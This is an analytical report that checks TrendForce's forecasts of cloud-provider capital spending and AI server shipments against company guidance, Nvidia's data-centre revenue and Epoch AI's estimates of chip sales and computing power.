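Most of TrendForce's revisions came soon after large American companies reported their quarterly results, when they often tell investors how much they plan to spend. In DRAMeXchange's *CSP CapEx Expected to Exceed US$600 Billion in 2026* (2025), TrendForce attributed its November increase to new earnings reports. Google had raised its planned spending for 2025 to $91–93 billion, Meta to $70–72 billion and Amazon to $125 billion.

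TrendForce's forecasts for individual companies in February 2026 were also close to the guidance the companies had given. TrendForce expected Alphabet, Google's parent, to spend more than $178.3 billion and Meta more than $124.5 billion. Before the next round of increases, Alphabet's guidance was $175–185 billion and Meta's was $115–135 billion, so both forecasts were within $2 billion of the middle of the range.

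Company guidance also accounts for most of the May total. TrendForce's *North American AI Data Center Expansion Drives 2026 CapEx* (2026) cites guidance of $190 billion for Microsoft, $180–190 billion for Google and $125–145 billion for Meta. At the midpoint of each range, these add up to $510 billion, or 61% of the $830 billion that TrendForce forecast for all nine companies. The rest depends more on TrendForce's own judgement. It expected Amazon's cloud division, AWS, to spend over $230 billion and quoted no guidance for it.

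Microsoft's financial year ends in June and Oracle's in May, so their guidance has to be adjusted to fit calendar years, and TrendForce does not explain how it does this. It also described $230 billion for AWS as growth of "over 50%", although that is 84% more than the $125 billion that Amazon as a whole had planned for 2025.

TrendForce may have been early in one case. In November 2025 it wrote that Meta aimed to spend $118 billion in 2026. According to TrendForce, Meta had by then said only that its spending would rise substantially again. Meta later gave a range of $115–135 billion, which put TrendForce's figure near the bottom.

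Following the companies' guidance helped TrendForce keep its spending forecasts up to date. On 29 April 2026, IDC (2026) expected four of the largest cloud providers to spend about $600 billion that year. A week later, after companies had raised their guidance, TrendForce's figures for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft added up to about $740 billion.

TrendForce's estimate of past spending also matches the actual figure. In August, TrendForce put the five North American companies at nearly 90% of the nine-company total for 2026 and expected the Chinese four to increase their spending by more than 80%. These figures imply that the North American five spent about $416 billion in 2025. *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, a chart from the American asset manager Vanguard, also gives actual 2025 spending as $416 billion. The match supports TrendForce's estimate if both cover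 the same companies, though rounding could move TrendForce's figure by several billion dollars.

Vanguard puts spending in 2026 at $777 billion, based partly on analysts' forecasts. TrendForce's August release implies just under $800 billion for the five North American companies, about 3% more. By October TrendForce had raised its total, which implies about $860 billion for the five if their share of the total was unchanged, or 11% more than Vanguard's figure.

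### Prices and the forecast for 2027

The last two times TrendForce raised its spending forecast, it did so between the companies' usual reporting dates and cited the supply chain rather than new company guidance. In August it expected the nine companies to spend about $1.3 trillion in 2027, nearly 50% more than in 2026. In October it raised the forecast to more than $1.5 trillion, or 60% growth, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*.

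TrendForce's forecast of cloud spending in 2027 is well above other estimates. Vanguard's chart shows about $1.1 trillion for that year, compared with roughly $1.35 trillion for the five North American companies if they keep a 90% share of TrendForce's total. DIGITIMES's *AI供應鏈2027仍有好光景 電力與監管壓力2028顯現* (2026) puts cloud providers' spending at about $1.17 trillion. Differences in which companies are counted could explain some of the gap, but the four Chinese companies are too small to explain most of it. So TrendForce is no longer simply following the consensus. Its record this far ahead is poor, since its first forecast for 2026 was far too low, but that is no reason to expect the same error again.

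TrendForce attributed the October increase to higher server prices, component shortages that pushed up suppliers' quotes, and suppliers that wanted payment in advance, according to 金融界's *2027年全球前九大超大型云端服务供应商资本支出总额有望突破1.5万亿美元* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site. The first two raise the cost of each server, and prepayment moves spending forward from a later year, so none of the three adds computing power in 2027.

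Higher prices were already raising the 2026 spending figures. In May TrendForce attributed about $25 billion of Microsoft's planned $190 billion in spending to more expensive components. Over the year to October 2026, it raised its forecast for growth in cloud spending from 24% to 106%, but its forecast for growth in AI server shipments rose only from "more than 20%" to nearly 31%. Besides higher prices, spending on buildings, power equipment and ordinary servers could explain some of that difference, as could a shift to more expensive AI racks.

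TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecasts that DRAM and NAND flash, the main kinds of working memory and storage chip, will take 47% of major cloud providers' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. With total spending up 50%, spending on everything else would fall by about 9%. If the 2026 total is 100, memory leaves 53 for everything else that year and 48 out of 150 in 2027.

A fall of that size is hard to reconcile with TrendForce's other forecasts. Memory at 68% of $1.3 trillion would cost about $884 billion. In October TrendForce expected the AI servers shipped to all buyers in 2027 to be worth nearly $920 billion, including their processors, networking and memory. The 68% may include advance payments or memory bought for inventory, or TrendForce's memory and server analysts may have used different assumptions. Until TrendForce explains the calculation, the figure is a better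 indication of how sharply it expects memory prices to rise than of what cloud providers will buy.

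## Nvidia's revenue, computing power and the use made by AI forecasters

Nvidia's data-centre revenue grew almost 13-fold between its fiscal years 2023 and 2026, while TrendForce's count of AI server shipments grew about 2.5-fold over roughly the same period. Both figures can be right, because Nvidia sold more high-end chips per server and charged more for each chip. Server shipments are therefore a poor guide to growth in spending or computing power.

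| Nvidia's fiscal year | Closest calendar year | Data-centre revenue | Growth | Of which compute | Growth in TrendForce's AI servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2022 | $15.0bn | – | $11.3bn | – |
| 2024 | 2023 | $47.5bn | 217% | $38.9bn | 38% |
| 2025 | 2024 | $115.3bn | 143% | $102.3bn | 46% |
| 2026 | 2025 | $193.7bn | 68% | $162.3bn | 24% |

The revenue figures up to fiscal 2025 come from the chip sales methodology of Epoch AI, a research group that studies how AI is developing. "Compute" covers GPUs and the processors and systems sold with them, and the rest is networking, the cables and switches that connect chips. The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026) gives the total for fiscal 2026. That year's compute figure is the sum of $111.0 billion for the first three quarters, from Epoch AI, and $51.3 billion for the fourth, from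 Constellation Research's *Nvidia Q4 shines, sees strong hyperscaler, enterprise demand*.

Nvidia's fiscal year ends in late January and is named for the year in which it ends. Fiscal 2025 ran from February 2024 to January 2025, so it should be compared with TrendForce's figures for 2024. This means comparing Nvidia's revenue growth of 143% in fiscal 2025 with server growth of 46% in 2024, not the 24% for 2025.

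The remaining difference of one month matters much less. In its February results, NVIDIA (2026) reported data-centre revenue of $62.3 billion for the fourth quarter of fiscal 2026, up 75% from a year earlier. If sales were spread evenly across each quarter, revenue was about $21 billion in January 2026 and about $12 billion in January 2025. Revenue for calendar 2025 would then be about $9 billion, or just under 5%, lower than for fiscal 2026.

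The gap between Nvidia's revenue and AI server shipments has widened again in 2026. NVIDIA (2026) reported data-centre revenue of $89.0 billion for the quarter that ended on 26 July, up 117% from a year earlier. For the quarter to 25 October, NVIDIA reported $107.6 billion, up 110%. Data-centre revenue for those two quarters combined was higher than for all of fiscal 2026, while TrendForce expects AI server shipments to grow by nearly 31% in 2026.

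Nvidia's accounts are a more reliable measure than a market researcher's estimates, but the US Securities and Exchange Commission is now investigating the company's accounting practices, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia faces accounting probe amid deepening turmoil*. The inquiry is at an early stage, its precise focus is not publicly known, and it could end without charges.

### TrendForce's dollar values against Nvidia's revenue

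TrendForce's estimates of the value of AI servers also grew more slowly than Nvidia's revenue. In July 2024, TrendForce expected that value to rise by 69% that year, less than half the growth in Nvidia's data-centre revenue. This gap is harder to explain than the gap in units. GPUs make up most of the cost of a high-end AI server, so the value of AI servers and Nvidia's revenue should move roughly together.

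TrendForce's estimate of the AI server market in 2023 looks too high. Its July 2024 figures imply that AI servers were worth about $111 billion that year, more than twice the $47.5 billion that Nvidia earned from data centres. Epoch AI quotes one estimate that the other parts of an eight-GPU H100 server add about 38% to the price of the GPUs. Adding 38% to all of Nvidia's data-centre revenue gives about $66 billion, and Google's TPUs add only about $3 billion at Epoch AI's prices. That leaves more than $40 billion for AMD's chips, Chinese chips, other ASICs and any reseller mark-ups during the H100 shortage, which seems too much for a year in which Nvidia dominated the market.

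If the 2023 value was too high, TrendForce's growth rate for 2024 was too low. TrendForce's later estimate of $205 billion for 2024 would raise the growth rate to about 85%, still well below Nvidia's 143%.

The two series were closer in 2025, when TrendForce expected the value of AI servers to rise by almost 48% and Nvidia's compute revenue rose by 59%. They have diverged again for 2026. If Nvidia's sales stay level in the current quarter, its data-centre revenue will be about $304 billion in the nine months to January 2027, or 77% of the $394 billion that TrendForce's October 2025 forecast implied for all companies' AI servers in the whole of 2026.

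### Revenue per Nvidia server in 2024

A rough calculation shows how much high-end hardware the average server in TrendForce's count contained. In July 2024 TrendForce forecast shipments of 1.67 million AI servers and put Nvidia's share at about 64%. Nvidia's compute revenue for fiscal 2025 was $102.3 billion:

0.64 × 1.67 million ≈ 1.07 million Nvidia servers

$102.3 billion ÷ 1.07 million ≈ $96,000 per server

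SemiAnalysis estimated in May 2023 that the eight GPUs in an H100 server cost about $195,000. The average Nvidia server in TrendForce's count therefore brought in about half that much.

Servers may have held many GPUs despite the low revenue per server, because some GPUs cost much less than the H100. Nvidia's H20 for the Chinese market sold for about $12,000 in 2024, so a server with eight of them would have brought in about $98,000, almost exactly the average revenue per server.

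Chip counts are a more direct check. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates add up to about 3.84 million Nvidia GPUs in 2024, including about 960,000 H20s. That is 3.6 GPUs for each of the 1.07 million servers, so the average server did hold far fewer than eight flagship GPUs.

Few servers would have matched that average. Epoch AI counts only Nvidia's flagship AI chips, excluding cheaper data-centre cards such as the L40, while TrendForce's count includes low-end servers. Kung's shares imply roughly 520,000 high-end Nvidia servers in 2024. If all 3.84 million flagship GPUs went into those, each held about 7.3 on average, close to a full set of eight. The average of 3.6 thus seems to combine about half a million nearly full servers with a similar number that had no flagship GPUs.

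Several adjustments would change the $96,000, mostly downwards:

- TrendForce later raised its 2024 total to about 1.72 million servers, which lowers the figure to about $93,000.
- Compute revenue includes CPUs, the links between chips, and about $2 billion of software and cloud services.
- Nvidia sells some complete servers. One 2023 estimate, which Epoch AI cites, put these at 20% of its data-centre revenue for H100 systems, so some of the money paid for parts other than GPUs.
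- Nvidia can book a sale before a contract manufacturer has finished the server. In a year of fast growth, revenue would then run ahead of shipments.

Nvidia's 64% share is the weakest input, since it may be a share of chips rather than of servers. A smaller share would raise the average revenue per server, but it would have to be about 31% for that average to reach $195,000.

### Why revenue outgrew shipments

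The main reason for the gap changed from year to year. In 2023 it was largely the higher price of each chip. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 770,000 flagship GPUs from February to December 2022 and 1.29 million in 2023. Adjusted for the missing month, unit sales grew by somewhat more than half, while compute revenue grew 3.4-fold. Meanwhile, buyers moved from the A100, at $10,000–15,000, to the H100, at $27,000–35,000.

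In 2024 the number of chips sold became the main driver of Nvidia's revenue growth. Nvidia sold three times as many flagship GPUs as in 2023, while the price of an H100 fell slightly. Because the number of AI servers rose by only 46%, the average server must have held about twice as many flagship GPUs as in 2023. Most of that increase probably came from the shift towards high-end servers in Kung's figures, rather than from servers of the same type holding more GPUs.

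Price became the main cause again in 2025. Nvidia sold about 25% more flagship GPUs in the first three quarters than in the same period of 2024, close to TrendForce's 24% growth in AI servers for the full year. But Epoch AI estimated that a Blackwell GPU in a GB200 system cost $33,000–42,000. Its successor in the GB300 cost perhaps 10–20% more.

Epoch AI calculates these chip counts by dividing revenue by estimated prices, so if its prices are too high, its counts are too low. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, disclosed that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell GPUs outside China by October 2025, which allows a partial check. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million Hopper GPUs, which is slightly too many, and 2.54 million Blackwell GPUs, which is about 15% too few. With Huang's Blackwell figure, the number of chips would have grown faster in 2025 and prices would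 explain less of the gap.

Whether Nvidia's rack-scale systems raise the value of each server, as TrendForce suggested for 2025, depends on how TrendForce counts them. SemiAnalysis puts the price of a GB200 NVL72 rack at $3.2–3.5 million. If TrendForce counts the whole rack as one server, that server costs about 12 times as much as an eight-GPU H100 server at $270,000. If it counts each of the rack's 18 trays as a server, as the evidence suggests, the price works out to about $178,000–194,000 per server. That is less than the H100 server's price, because each tray has only four GPUs, but well above TrendForce's 2024 average of $119,000 for all AI servers.

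Racks also let Nvidia sell more of the equipment around the chips. According to The Energy Mag, Nvidia's networking revenue rose by 142% in fiscal 2026, which the company attributed to NVLink, which connects the GPUs in a Blackwell rack. Networking accounted for about $18 billion of that year's $78 billion increase in data-centre revenue. This spending does not raise TrendForce's server count, and there was little of it when most AI servers were stand-alone machines.

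### Growth in computing power

Computing power has grown faster than servers or revenue. Epoch AI adds up different chips by converting each into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same rated speed. One B200, the first widely sold Blackwell GPU, counts as about 2.5 H100s, and one H20 as about 0.15.

The table shows growth in 2025 on each measure. Every figure except the one for servers compares about nine months of 2025 with the same months of 2024.

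| Measure | Growth in 2025 |
|---|---|
| AI servers, all suppliers (TrendForce, full year) | 24% |
| Nvidia flagship GPUs | 25% |
| Nvidia data-centre revenue | 65% |
| Computing power of Nvidia flagship GPUs | 186% |

Nvidia's customers got nearly three times as much new computing power from only a quarter more chips. Revenue grew much less than computing power because each dollar bought about 1.7 times as much of it. Some of the gain per chip came from the fall in H20 sales after the US restricted exports, since H20s add little computing power for their number.

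Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, published in October 2026, gives the most recent estimate for the whole industry. The capacity added each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, down from roughly six in 2023, when H100s first shipped in volume. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips arrive in quantity.

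If that rate holds for the rest of the year, new computing power will have grown about 6.3-fold between 2024 and 2026, while TrendForce's figures for AI server shipments grow about 1.6-fold. The average AI server shipped in 2026 would then have nearly four times the computing power of one shipped in 2024. Using TrendForce's shipment growth to estimate the growth in computing power would miss most of the increase.

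Epoch AI's earlier estimate, from January 2026 data, was higher, at 3.3 times a year (90% confidence interval: 2.7 to 4.1). Epoch AI fitted a single trend to all the quarters since 2022, so the exceptional growth of 2023 raised the average. It also assumed that Amazon had deployed about 2.5 million Trainium2 chips by the end of 2025, but Amazon then disclosed a figure of 1.4 million.

H100-equivalents are also an imperfect measure of computing power, because they are based on each chip's maximum rated speed in number formats of eight bits or more. They don't account for memory, networking or how much of that speed a real workload achieves. The estimates also count chips sold, some of which may sit unused for months until a data centre has enough power to run them.

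### What Epoch AI took from TrendForce

Epoch AI does not use TrendForce's server counts in its estimates of chip sales. For Nvidia and AMD, it splits each quarter's revenue among the chip models on sale, then divides each share by an estimated price. For Google's TPUs, it works from the revenue of Broadcom, which helps design the chips and arranges their manufacture. It relies mainly on the company's disclosure for Amazon, and on estimates by other analysts, including SemiAnalysis and Bernstein, for Huawei.

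Server counts would be of little help in this method because they don't show which chips were sold or how many, and a researcher needs both to calculate computing power. The chip counts in TrendForce's paid data would be more useful, but Epoch AI does not cite them.

Epoch AI cites TrendForce in its estimate for Cambricon, a Chinese chip designer. TrendForce reported that cloud AI chips brought in 99.6% of Cambricon's revenue in the first half of 2025, which supports treating the company's total revenue as AI chip revenue. Epoch AI also cites a TrendForce article that relayed a media estimate that Cambricon's main chip, the Siyuan 590, is about 80% as fast as an A100. These citations have almost no effect on the global total, because Cambricon sold about 110,000 of the chips in 2025, equal to roughly 29,000 H100s, while all the designers in the dataset together sold more than 10 million H100-equivalents.

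TrendForce matters more in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*, a dataset on how much of the world's chip-making capacity AI uses. The dataset covers the most advanced processor wafers, HBM and CoWoS packaging. To estimate AI's share of packaging capacity each quarter, its model multiplies the number of chips by the packaging each one needs, shifts the result back about eight weeks to allow for production time, and divides it by TSMC's total packaging capacity.

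TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity, so Epoch AI takes year-end figures from industry reports and draws a straight line between them. The figure for the end of 2025, 65,000–75,000 wafers a month, comes from TrendForce and SemiWiki, a semiconductor industry site. An error in this figure would change the estimate of how scarce packaging was, but not the estimates of chip sales or computing power.

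The same dataset can be used to test an older TrendForce forecast. In July 2024 TrendForce expected CoWoS capacity to reach 550,000–600,000 "units" by the end of 2025, with growth approaching 80%. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia used about 377,000 packaging wafers in 2025, or 59% of the total, which implies capacity of about 640,000. If TrendForce's units were wafers per year, its forecast was about 6–14% too low. Its growth forecast was very close to the implied increase from 2024 of about 84%. The test is not fully independent, because TrendForce is one of the sources for the later capacity figure.

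Epoch AI also uses TrendForce to check its results for HBM. The two sets of estimates give each designer's share of the value of HBM consumed in 2025:

| Designer | TrendForce | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 68% | 69% |
| AMD | 10% | 7% |
| Google | 9% | 8% |
| Amazon | 8% | 6% |

No pair differs by more than three percentage points. This agreement is better evidence for TrendForce's knowledge of AI chips than any comparison of server totals, because Epoch AI used a different method, calculating its figures from company revenue and the amount of memory in each chip. The shares for Nvidia's packaging in 2024 are also fairly close, at 48.5% in Kung's slides and 53.4% in Epoch AI's dataset.

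Kung's forecast for 2025, which implied roughly 5.6 million high-end Nvidia GPUs, was less accurate. By 26 October, Nvidia had sold about 3.6 million by Epoch AI's count, or about 4 million if Huang's higher Blackwell figure is right. To reach 5.6 million, Nvidia would have had to sell at least 1.6 million more in the last nine weeks of the year, but it had been selling a little over 1 million a quarter. US restrictions on the H20 explain part of the shortfall, since Epoch AI estimates that they left Nvidia with 600,000–700,000 finished chips it could not sell.
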